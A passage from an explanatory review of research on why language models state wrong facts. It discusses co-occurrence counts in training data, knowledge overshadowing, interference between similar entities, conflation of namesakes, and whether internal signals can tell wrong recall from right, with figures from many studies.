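The additive account does not explain why Chicago would score higher than Honolulu. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training text. In their hypothetical example, "Canada" appears with "Toronto" more often than with "Ottawa", so a model names Toronto as the capital.

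They tested GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models, all trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. For facts covering 41 relations, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and a possible answer, and calculated

P(answer | subject) = documents with both ÷ documents with the subject

Models of every size were less accurate when this share was low for the right answer. Fine-tuning made them more accurate overall but did not remove the pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, but their training data are not public, so Kang and Choi used counts from the Pile instead.

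Relying on co-occurrence is often a good strategy. When the researchers allowed only answers that fit the relation, choosing the one that appeared most often with the subject was right about 60 per cent of the time, as often as GPT-J.

Frequent co-occurrence can mislead a model. GPT-J said that Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo, which appears with the name in 43 documents, instead of Kyoto, which appears with it in 14. The wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one in only 38 per cent of GPT-J's errors, so co-occurrence explains only some errors.

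The proportion was much higher for rare facts. It was 95 per cent when the right answer appeared in only about 1 per cent of the subject's documents, and zero when it appeared in all of them. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because almost any plausible wrong answer will appear in more than 1 per cent of the documents, but none can appear more often than a right answer that is in every document. GPT-J's wrong answers for the rarest facts appeared, on average, in 26 per cent of the subject's documents, which is more informative because an arbitrary wrong answer would probably appear in far fewer.

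These results are correlations. In a controlled test, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*) invented 20,000 people and varied how well a surname predicted facts such as birth city. The surname determined the fact with probability ρ, and otherwise they chose the fact at random. They then trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on biographies of these people. As ρ rose, the models became worse at recalling facts about people in the training data, and larger models did no better. Since only ρ changed, this is good evidence that a strong association can cause errors about facts the model has seen.

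Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and three other models on SimpleQA. They measured association as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the model's answer, divided by the number that mention either. When this overlap was higher, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that association makes wrong answers more stable, but it does not show that it made the models choose them.

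The direction of a fact matters too. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that OLMo models recognise a fact more readily when it runs from a common entity to a rare one than the reverse. Under Kang and Choi's measure, we would expect the opposite. If one entity appears in 10,000 documents, another in 100, and the two appear together in 50, the rare entity appears in 0.5 per cent of the common one's documents, while the common entity appears in 50 per cent of the rare one's. The results may not conflict, because recognising a fact is easier than producing it, but a single measure of co-occurrence is unlikely to explain both.

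### Knowledge overshadowing

Co-occurrence counts are the same whatever the question asks about the subject. A related explanation, called knowledge overshadowing, is that the model gives too little weight to the words that distinguish one question from another.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, define it for a prompt with two conditions, A and B. A overshadows B if

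p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

for the model's answer y, so that B makes almost no difference. When they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, for instance, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In their count of the training data, mentions of male AI scientists outnumbered mentions of female ones by 431 to 0. Large imbalances are not always necessary. When they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Einstein, although affirmative statements outnumbered negative ones by only 11,365 to 7,265.

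*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, defines overshadowing in more detail. It considers two sets of true statements that share some tokens, *X*. In the more common set, *X* and a distinguishing part, *a*, lead to the answer *Y_a*. In the less common set, *X* and a different part, *b*, lead to *Y_b*. Overshadowing occurs when the model is given *X* and *b* but answers *Y_a*.

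In the Obama example, the shared part would be "Obama" and "city", and the distinguishing part would be "born" or "worked". If the training text contains many more statements connecting him with Chicago, the model may learn to answer "Chicago" from the shared part alone.

The paper measures the effect with a relative error rate, R:

R = p(Y_a | X, b) ÷ p(Y_a | X, a)

If a model answers "Chicago" to 60 per cent of questions about where Obama worked and to 30 per cent of questions about where he was born, R is 30/60, or 0.5. Dividing by 60 adjusts for how well the model has learned the common answer.

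### Training models on unbalanced facts

In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, so that earlier training would not affect the results. One such fact might be that an invented person would conduct groundbreaking research in psychology in 2028. The common kind of statement outnumbered the rare kind by 10 to 1 in some training sets and by up to 100 to 1 in others. The table gives R, as a percentage, for questions about when and where events took place.

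| Model | Time, 10:1 | Time, 100:1 | Place, 10:1 | Place, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 59.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 60.0 |

The researchers interpret overshadowing as overgeneralization, in which the model learns a broad pattern and applies it to the exceptions. In support, they found that stronger weight decay, a common way to make a model generalize better, increased these errors.

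For the 2025 paper, they trained models from scratch on short sequences of random tokens, which let them control three variables:

- P, the popularity ratio, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- L, the length ratio, is the length of the shared and distinguishing parts together, divided by the length of the distinguishing part. A seven-token prompt with one distinguishing token has an L of 7.
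- S is the number of parameters in the model.

They varied one at a time and fitted the results with three equations:

R(P) = α log(P ÷ P₀)  R(L) = β log(L ÷ L₀)  R(S) = γ log(S ÷ S₀)

The constants in these equations come from the fits. Each doubling of P, L or S raises R by a fixed amount. The researchers then used the fitted law to predict error rates in models they fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0 per cent of the actual rate, equivalent to predicting 54 per cent when the actual rate is 50 per cent.

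The law can hold only over a limited range. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, R for Llama-2-7B was 78.5 per cent at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 100 per cent at 100 to 1. Extending the same line to 1,000 to 1 would give 121.5 per cent, which would require the model to give the common answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

The effect of size is also less clear than the law implies. In the same tests, average R for the Pythia models rose only from 77.3 per cent at 160 million parameters to 82.1 per cent at 2.8 billion. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest. The table shows a larger difference between Llama-2-7B and Pythia-410M, but those models differ in more than size.

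*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that the error rate, R, depends heavily on how long training lasts. Pythia models were trained on similar data, in which many different tokens led to one answer and a single token led to another. R often rose to nearly 100 per cent early in training and then fell to zero. Larger models began to make the errors sooner but also recovered sooner. These results are hard to reconcile with a law in which larger models make more of these errors, because that law is based on models trained until they converged.

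Huang and colleagues suggest that a model learns the common statements first because they account for most of its early errors. After that, the rare statements account for more of the remaining error, and training starts to correct them. As the model recovered from overshadowing, it developed attention heads that gave high weight to the distinguishing token, and it lost some of these heads when overshadowing worsened. In a model that answers "Chicago", the corresponding fault would be too little attention to "born".

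### From controlled training to large models

Large pretrained models also learn from unbalanced text, so the basic effect probably carries over to them. The counts from OLMo's and GPT-J's training data support this. The law's constants and its claim about size are much less likely to carry over. A large model sees the same fact in many wordings and contexts, and according to the 2025 paper, nobody can measure the popularity of real-world facts precisely.

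Fine-tuning on invented facts can itself cause errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that even a small number of completely new facts can cause severe hallucinations, including on other tasks. Learning these facts reduced the model's attention to key entities, while training on facts it already knew increased it. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu) reports that models fine-tuned on limited text tend to learn which words appear together instead of the facts themselves. Both effects could make overshadowing look stronger in these experiments than it is after ordinary pretraining.

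The evidence on frontier models is behavioural. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use a fact that decides between two plausible answers. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In one illustration, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact is that the scientist did not formulate special relativity.

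The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. GPT-5.2, with high thinking effort, chose the wrong scientist in 10.3 per cent of questions, but it had answered both separate questions correctly in 53 per cent of these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors on 23.9 per cent of questions with low effort and 6.2 per cent with high effort. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no errors. The models therefore seem to have more difficulty recalling the facts and applying them together than comparing two descriptions.

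Hu and colleagues propose that a model gives a wrong answer when that answer's association is much more frequent in the training text. Their mathematical argument assumes that once the prompt has named the candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between them. This assumes much of the conclusion, because a deciding fact in the prompt should change that balance. They say the assumption holds only in some cases, and they did not measure the training frequencies.

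The researchers tested a simpler version of the idea, that models prefer the more famous scientist, and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 with high effort got 8.2 per cent of questions wrong when the wrong candidate was more famous, compared with 13.5 per cent of the rest. All the other models showed the same pattern. They conclude that any bias must come from associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field. Because the two scientists are similar, some of these errors may also come from mixing them up.

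### Amplifying the neglected words

If a model neglects "born", comparing its answers with and without that word should reveal the word's influence. The method proposed in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, called CoDA, is based on this idea and needs no further training. It masks parts of the prompt in turn to find words that the model may be neglecting. It then scores each possible next token, y, by comparing the full prompt, X, with the masked one, X′:

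score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

In an invented example, masking "born" raises the probability of Chicago from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of Honolulu from 0.3 to 0.1. Chicago's score is log(0.5 ÷ 0.6), or about −0.18, and Honolulu's is log(0.3 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.10. The method therefore chooses Honolulu, although the model originally gave Chicago the higher probability.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, first when the model always chose the most probable token and then with CoDA.

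| Test | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap (proverbs) | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Overshadowing (time) | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Overshadowing (synthetic) | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

The gains are large, but they don't show that the method would correct an error about Obama's birthplace. In MemoTrap, the model must give a familiar proverb an unusual ending, and in NQ-Swap, it is given a passage that contradicts what it has learned. Both prompts contain the information needed for the right answer. The overshadowing tests use a dataset the researchers designed to produce this kind of error.

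The method can also favour the wrong word, because it scores words by how much their probability rises in relative terms. If including "born" raised the probability of Jakarta from 0.005 to 0.03, Jakarta would score log 6, or about 1.79, and beat Honolulu. CoDA excludes tokens with less than 1 per cent of the top token's probability, but Jakarta would pass that test.

### Two stored answers to the same question

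The training text sometimes contains conflicting answers. *HALoGEN* (2025) gives the example of news articles that say Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say Kenya.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied how models choose between such answers. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies, which differed only in the university or employer they named. They trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on these texts, then trained a second copy of each on only one biography per person.

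In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, both copies' predictions became more certain until about layer 40. After that, predictions kept becoming more certain in the copy with one biography per person, but became less certain in the other copy as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers.

The researchers then tried to make the models switch answers. In one method, they replaced the output of a late attention layer with the output from the copy that had seen only one biography. In the other, they selected 30 attention heads that supported the desired answer and multiplied their outputs by five. They also tried both methods on real entities, using texts in which they had replaced some facts with false ones. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended.

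| Model | One layer, invented people | One layer, real entities | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

These interventions show that late attention heads can determine which of two stored answers a model gives. The second method's success is less surprising than it looks, because it greatly strengthens heads that already favour the desired answer. Both methods worked less well for real entities, perhaps because the models had also learned about those entities from their original training text.

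Pham and colleagues found no fixed set of heads that settles such conflicts in general. When they changed only the heads important for at least half of the people, no model switched its answer in more than 29.3 per cent of cases involving real entities. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two answers and that the stronger signal determines the output, which fits the additive account. They did not examine the MLPs, which could also affect the outcome.

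The conflict in these experiments differs from the Chicago error because nothing in a question about an invented person's university indicates which of the two biographies to trust, so the model can only follow the stronger association. But in a question about Obama's birthplace, the word "born" is enough to rule out Chicago if the model has learned which city goes with which relation.

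## How does a model confuse one entity with another?

Conflation occurs when a model attributes to one entity a fact that belongs to another. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu and Michelle Obama in Chicago, so a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago may have recalled her birthplace instead of his. Confusing the city where he was born with the city where he worked is a different error.

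A model can confuse one entity with another in three situations. The two may share a name, like the swimmer Dick Hanley and the American football figure Dick Hanley. They may have different names but properties so similar that the model represents them in nearly the same way. Or a name may only partly match a known one, as "Christian Ronaldo" does "Cristiano Ronaldo".

A wrong answer that is true of someone else does not prove that the model confused the two people. Nearly every city is somebody's birthplace, so even a blind guess at where a person was born will fit someone else. Researchers need evidence that the answer depends on a particular other entity, for example that it changes when they suppress the model's representation of that entity. There seems to be no such evidence for a mix-up that arose naturally in a large model. The existing research consists of circuit studies of correct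 recall, mathematical theory, measurements of how models represent names, and tests of models' answers.

### Combining the parts of a name

"Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so a model must combine them before it can look up the basketball player. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that in Pythia 2.8B, early attention heads copy information about the first name to the position of the surname, so the next layers receive roughly the sum of the two names' vectors. The team isolated the five MLP layers that look up the athlete's sport. On a filtered set of two-token names, these layers alone gave the right sport 86 per cent of the time.

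A simple sum cannot tell people apart. Suppose that each token adds a fixed amount to the score for basketball, and that the model answers "basketball" when the total exceeds a threshold θ. To get two real players right, it needs

Michael + Jordan > θ  and  Tim + Duncan > θ

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

(Michael + Duncan) + (Tim + Jordan) > 2θ

At least one of the crossed names, Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, must therefore also exceed the threshold, regardless of that person's profession. To avoid this, the model needs a response to "Michael" and "Jordan" together that neither name produces alone. MLPs can compute this logical AND because they are non-linear.

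The team tested two accounts of how models recall facts about people. In the simpler account, each neuron recognises several full names and adds facts about those people in a single step. A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but other neurons would respond to different sets of names, so the right facts would add up across neurons and the wrong ones would average out.

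This account predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, however, a neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another, except for a pair of facts that were both years. The layers also relied on one another's output, although the account predicts that they work in parallel.

A third test measured how far the effect E of a full name exceeds the sum of its parts:

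excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surnames) − E(other first names, Jordan) + E(neither)

The excess is zero if the model just adds the parts and positive if it computes an AND. For the median athlete, the neurons that feed directly into an important extraction head produced only about 23 per cent of the excess. Much of the combining therefore happens in earlier steps.

The other account, called hash and lookup, has two stages. Early MLPs turn each full name into a vector unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token with it, and later MLPs look up the facts. If the strict version were right, the early layers would hold no information about sports and would treat known and unknown names alike. However, probes read the sport with gradually increasing accuracy from layer to layer, and MLP outputs were larger for known names. The early layers still broke up much of the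 additive structure, so a looser version, in which they also contribute some knowledge, may be right.

The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.89. Removing its effect raised the model's loss (prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even so, the team wrote that their attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup had "mostly failed". It is still unclear how the neurons combine the tokens, although the reason the model must combine them is clear.

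The additive structure that remains after the early layers could cause a model to confuse entities. If "Obama" contributes some facts regardless of the first name, the activation for Barack could contain part of what the model has learned about Michelle. The team did not test this.

### Interference between similar entities

Even if a model combines the parts of each name correctly, it may store information about similar people in overlapping ways. An associative memory, a simple mathematical model of storage, shows how this overlap can produce a wrong answer.

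Suppose that a single matrix of weights, W, stores only birthplaces. Each person i has a subject vector sᵢ of length 1, and oᵢ is the vector for that person's birthplace. The matrix is a sum with one term per person:

W = Σᵢ oᵢsᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by person j's vector retrieves that person's birthplace:

Wsⱼ = Σᵢ oᵢ(sᵢ · sⱼ) = oⱼ + Σ₍ᵢ≠ⱼ₎ (sᵢ · sⱼ)oᵢ

The right birthplace has a weight of 1, because the dot product of a unit-length vector with itself is 1. The result also contains every other person's birthplace, weighted by how similar that person's vector is to sⱼ. If all the vectors are perpendicular, these extra weights are zero and recall is perfect.

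Now suppose Obama's vector has a similarity of 0.6 with the vectors of two people born in Chicago and zero with everyone else's. Honolulu has a weight of 1, but Chicago has a weight of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If the vectors for the two cities are perpendicular, the memory returns Chicago, even though it stored Obama's birthplace correctly and even if no text ever mentioned Obama and Chicago together. With only one such person, Chicago would have a weight of 0.6 and the memory would return Honolulu.

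Some overlap is unavoidable when a memory holds many facts, because at most d vectors of d numbers can be perpendicular to one another. But the overlap can be very small. Two random vectors typically have a similarity of about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a memory of this form can store roughly d² facts if the vectors are random and no two subjects have the same answer.

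When subjects share answers, the capacity may be as low as d, possibly because small overlaps add up when they all favour the same answer, as in the Chicago example. For K people born in Chicago whose vectors are random, the combined overlap with Obama's vector typically has size √(K/d), which reaches 1 when K equals d.

An MLP can reduce interference. In the one Nichani and colleagues constructed, the weight of another person's answer is the similarity raised to a power k. The table gives the total weight of a wrong answer shared by two similar people, when the right answer has weight 1.

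| Similarity of each person | k = 1 (linear) | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.31 |

Squaring restores the right answer when the similarity is 0.6, but at 0.9 even a power of four gives the wrong one. A non-linear memory should therefore confuse only entities with very similar vectors, or those with many moderately similar neighbours that share an answer.

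Nichani and colleagues also constructed a one-layer transformer that recalls every fact correctly if its parameter count grows roughly in line with the number of facts. In one version, attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's, and an MLP uses the sum to look up the answer. With random vectors, two sums that share either part have a similarity of about 0.5. A question about Obama's birthplace is therefore about as similar to one about Tim Duncan's birthplace as to one about where Obama worked. If two people's vectors have a similarity of 0.6, the questions about their birthplaces have a similarity of (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.8.

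Training can also produce errors that only look like conflation. A simplified transformer, trained on many more subjects than relations, first learns to answer from the relation alone. If asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would give the capital of a random country. Its answer does not depend on the subject, so it has not confused France with that other country.

The theory omits much of what matters in a large model. Its vectors are random, so it does not predict how similar the vectors of two politicians would be. It covers only one layer and treats each subject as a single token, so it leaves out how a model combines the tokens of a name. Each relation also has a separate set of answers, which rules out confusing a birthplace with a workplace. Nichani and colleagues leave open how far larger models use similar memories, and their derivation shows only that interference could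 cause conflation.

Behavioural tests give some evidence that models confuse entities more when they are similar. *ALCUNA* (2023) tested models on invented entities derived from real ones. Most models were worse at telling an invented entity from the real one when the two shared more properties, although similarity made almost no difference to ChatGPT. Giving the invented entity a name one character away from the real one also increased confusion slightly. These models are old, and because the invented entities were new to them, the tests do not show how models confuse entities that they learned about in training.

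### How well models separate entities

The amount of interference depends on how far apart a model's representations of real entities are. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured this in GPT-2, Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They recorded the activation at the last token of each entity's name in about 160,000 sentences.

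For each entity, they drew a boundary around the average of its activations, then checked how many of the activations inside belonged to other entities and how many of the entity's own fell outside. They combined the two results into a score, where 1 means complete separation. They measured this score for names of varying difficulty and summarised the results as an area under the curve, which is not the same as AUROC.

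The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that can refer to several entities and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities that have several names. Separation develops over the early layers. In Llama-2-7B, the country Georgia and the US state Georgia are mixed together at the start and clearly separate by layer 8, and the score for ambiguous names rises from 0.38 to 0.87. Separation was weakest for entities whose names look very different from each other, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.5 on these entities.

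These scores may overstate how well models separate entities in ordinary use. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and read the activation at the name's second appearance, after the model had processed the whole sentence once. Normally, the activation at a name cannot reflect later words, so in "Georgia has a population of", the activation at "Georgia" does not reflect the rest of the prompt.

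The researchers also reduced each activation to 20 numbers, using a method that looks for directions in which the labeled entities differ. Entities could be well separated in those directions and still overlap in the ones the model uses to look up facts. And the score detects only mix-ups between entities in the dataset. The researchers point out that a model could confuse Barack Obama with Michelle Obama without affecting the score if either was missing from the dataset.

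Sakata and colleagues found that better separation went with better answers, but only weakly. They inserted the activation for a name, such as San Diego, into a prompt that asked Llama-2-13B whether it meant San Diego or San Francisco. With activations from the best early layer, the model was right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation between an entity's separation score and the model's accuracy was about 0.18, so separation accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

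In another test, Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, changing only the name used for each organisation. For 20 organisations whose alternative names look alike, the most common answer made up 71 per cent of the model's answers on average. For 20 whose names are very different, it made up 39 per cent. They attribute the difference to confused representations, but some of the alternative names may be rare, and an unfamiliar name could lead the model to a different guess without it mistaking the organisation for another.

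### Two entities with the same name

If two people have the same name, combining its tokens correctly does not identify which person a question is about. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on whether historical records from the Mongol world refer to the same person. Given only the names, every model scored zero out of five when different people had identical names. No rule based only on the name could have distinguished them. Models that also had information from historical sources were 87 to 100 per cent accurate on larger sets of names from different languages and scripts.

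A question that gives only a shared name is incomplete. A good answer would ask who the user means or cover several people, but combining their facts into one person is a clear error. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) tested how often models do this. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people, and asked five models to write a biography for each name. The prompt included the five Wikipedia passages that a search system ranked most relevant, which were often about different people.

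Llama-2-13B-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. These dates belong to two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a football figure who died in 1970. A reader would think that one man had lived for 34 years.

A common measure of accuracy, FActScore, misses this error because it checks each statement separately:

FActScore = statements that Wikipedia supports ÷ all statements

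Chiang and Lee introduced D-FActScore, a stricter measure than FActScore. When a reader would take several statements to be about one person, D-FActScore requires a single person's Wikipedia page to support them all. A biography that merged three men called John Hemming scored 100 per cent on FActScore but 71 per cent on D-FActScore. The table shows averages from human checks of 100 biographies per model.

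| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama nearly always wrote as if there were only one person, even though its facts were about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually distinguished between people. Llama's size made little difference in an automatic evaluation of all 500 names. Its D-FActScore was 86.0 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 86.4 per cent with 70 billion.

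The models did not seem to favour the most famous of the people who shared a name. When the passages covered several people but the biography described only one, the models chose the person with the most Wikipedia page views 45 to 55 per cent of the time. The passages covered about two people with the name on average, so a random choice would give a similar result.

None of this shows how models recall facts from memory, because the passages supplied the facts. Many of the passages also had titles that identified the person, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". A model working from memory has no such labels, so it might conflate people more often. It might also do so less often, because the prompt would not present facts about several people side by side. The models are also several years old.

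*To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) comes closer to testing recall from memory. It used names that refer both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, and kept only those for which the models could describe both meanings. When a question made sense for only one meaning, the models chose the right one for 85.3 per cent of entities. Adding a hint, as in "the founding year for company Apple", raised this to 90.5 per cent. With the hint, accuracy was 99 per cent for the meaning a model preferred, so most of the remaining errors must have involved the other meaning. Models can therefore use the wrong entity even when they have the right information and the prompt states which entity is meant.

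Some conflation happens after a model has produced its facts. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure for turning a model's output into a database. In one case, the model correctly listed Eleonora Gonzaga, who died in 1550, as an influence on her son, the Italian duke Guidobaldo II della Rovere. The procedure then matched her name to another Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622, and merged the two women.

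There is no circuit evidence on namesakes. In the closest experiment, Pham and colleagues trained models on two conflicting biographies of one invented person. It is comparable because nothing in the texts shows whether they describe one person or two. But real namesakes usually differ in profession, dates and nationality, not just in a single detail. A model could use those differences to tell them apart, and the experiment does not show how.

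A direct test for conflation could use the name Michael Jordan, which the basketball player shares with a prominent machine-learning researcher. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for the basketball player were active when it gave a wrong fact about the researcher, and suppressing them corrected the answer, that would be good evidence that the model had confused the two men.

### Names that only partly match

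A slightly altered name can fail to activate what a model has learned about the original. Ferrando and colleagues found an unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 that is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", although each differs only slightly from a name the model knows. The model evidently does more than count the familiar parts of a name. But these examples are not a systematic test, and they do not show how often the model mistakes an altered name for the original.

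Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) provide broader behavioural evidence in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They used Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader from an alternative or mistaken name to the right article, such as from "Christian Ronaldo" to Cristiano Ronaldo. They asked 13 models the same question using each name, across 15,888 pairs of names.

Models were most consistent when only punctuation, accents or other details of spelling changed, and least consistent for aliases and abbreviations. Common mistakes, including misspellings and wrong names, generally fell in between. So a mistaken name often, but not always, led to the same outcome as the correct one. Pythia-12B correctly called Stan Coveleski a baseball player, but called the misspelled "Stan Covaleski" an actor. In some cases, it did better with an alternative name. For one Spanish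 footballer, it answered "baseball" under the name José García Castro and "soccer" under his nickname, Pepillo II.

Accuracy depended partly on how often the name in the question appeared in the training text, and partly on how often the entity appeared there under any name. This suggests that models share some knowledge across an entity's names instead of storing separate facts for each.

This sharing is usually helpful, because someone who types "Christian Ronaldo" probably means the footballer. But if a less famous person had that name, it would cause the model to confuse the two. Nishida and colleagues removed alternative names that exactly matched another entity's name in Wikidata, so their results show how well models tolerate mistakes, not how often they give one person's facts to another. A consistent outcome can also mean the model was wrong both times.

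A model can also mistake a person's name for a different kind of entity when the two names are spelled almost the same. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) used about 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral or other non-human entity. Models sometimes mistook these names for the other kind of entity or failed to recognise them as names.

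*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides the clearest cases of models accepting altered names. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and checked that none appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters treated the new terms and names as real in 33.4 per cent of answers to questions about what they meant, and in 16.2 per cent of answers to questions about whether they existed. Overall rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen report that frontier models also fail to abstain on some of these names, especially when the question assumes that they are real.

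These failures show that familiar parts in a name do not reliably stop a model from inventing an answer, and may encourage it to. They do not show that the model has mistaken the new name for a particular known one. A model could describe the "Delta Air train crash" from what the words suggest, without recalling any real accident. Detecting conflation would require checking whether the invented details match those of the entity the name came from.

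In a classic psychology test, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. They miss the error because Moses is close enough to Noah in meaning, not in spelling. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* to explain what they call a semantic illusion, a wrong answer that a model can correct under an equivalent prompt.

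Kim and colleagues did not test substitutions of this kind. They rephrased questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without changing their meaning, so they could not replace Noah with Moses. They classed 62 per cent of wrong answers as semantic illusions when they used ten rephrasings and prompts that did not invite the model to express uncertainty. That figure measures how often a different prompt recovers the right answer, not how often a model accepts the wrong entity. They also did not trace the circuits behind these errors, so it is unknown whether a model that answers "two" has activated its representation of Noah or has relied on the words "animals" and "ark".

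## Can internal signals or confidence tell a wrong recall from a right one?

If a model's internal activity or confidence differed when its answer was wrong, developers could catch errors they cannot prevent. They could then flag the answer, look up the fact, or train the model to decline. Many studies have found such differences, but these may only distinguish recalling from guessing. If so, they could miss errors like giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, where the model is recalling something it has learned about him.

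In a paper first posted in October 2025, Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on its knowledge of the subject, and carry little information about whether its answer is true.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

The researchers sorted errors by how much a model's next-token probabilities changed when they blocked attention to the person's name. They measured the change from the original probabilities (P) to the new ones (Q) with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

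JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of p log₂(p ÷ m) over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and 1 if it moves all the probability to different tokens. Suppose a model gives Chicago 90 per cent and Portland 10 per cent. If blocking attention to "Obama" cuts Chicago to 10 per cent and raises Portland to 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.53. If Chicago falls only to 80 per cent, it is about 0.01.

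The cut-off between associated and unassociated errors is the average divergence for correct answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

### How associated errors resemble correct answers

Cheang and colleagues compared the three groups at each stage of recall. At the subject's tokens, LLaMA's activations were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5 per cent smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. Attention then carried a larger contribution from these tokens to the end of the prompt for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors.

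The researchers measured how similar the activations at the end of the prompt were within each group, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. In the early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 for every group, probably because the prompts use only four templates. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Information about a particular person makes the activations less alike, and without much of it they stay close to what the template alone produces.

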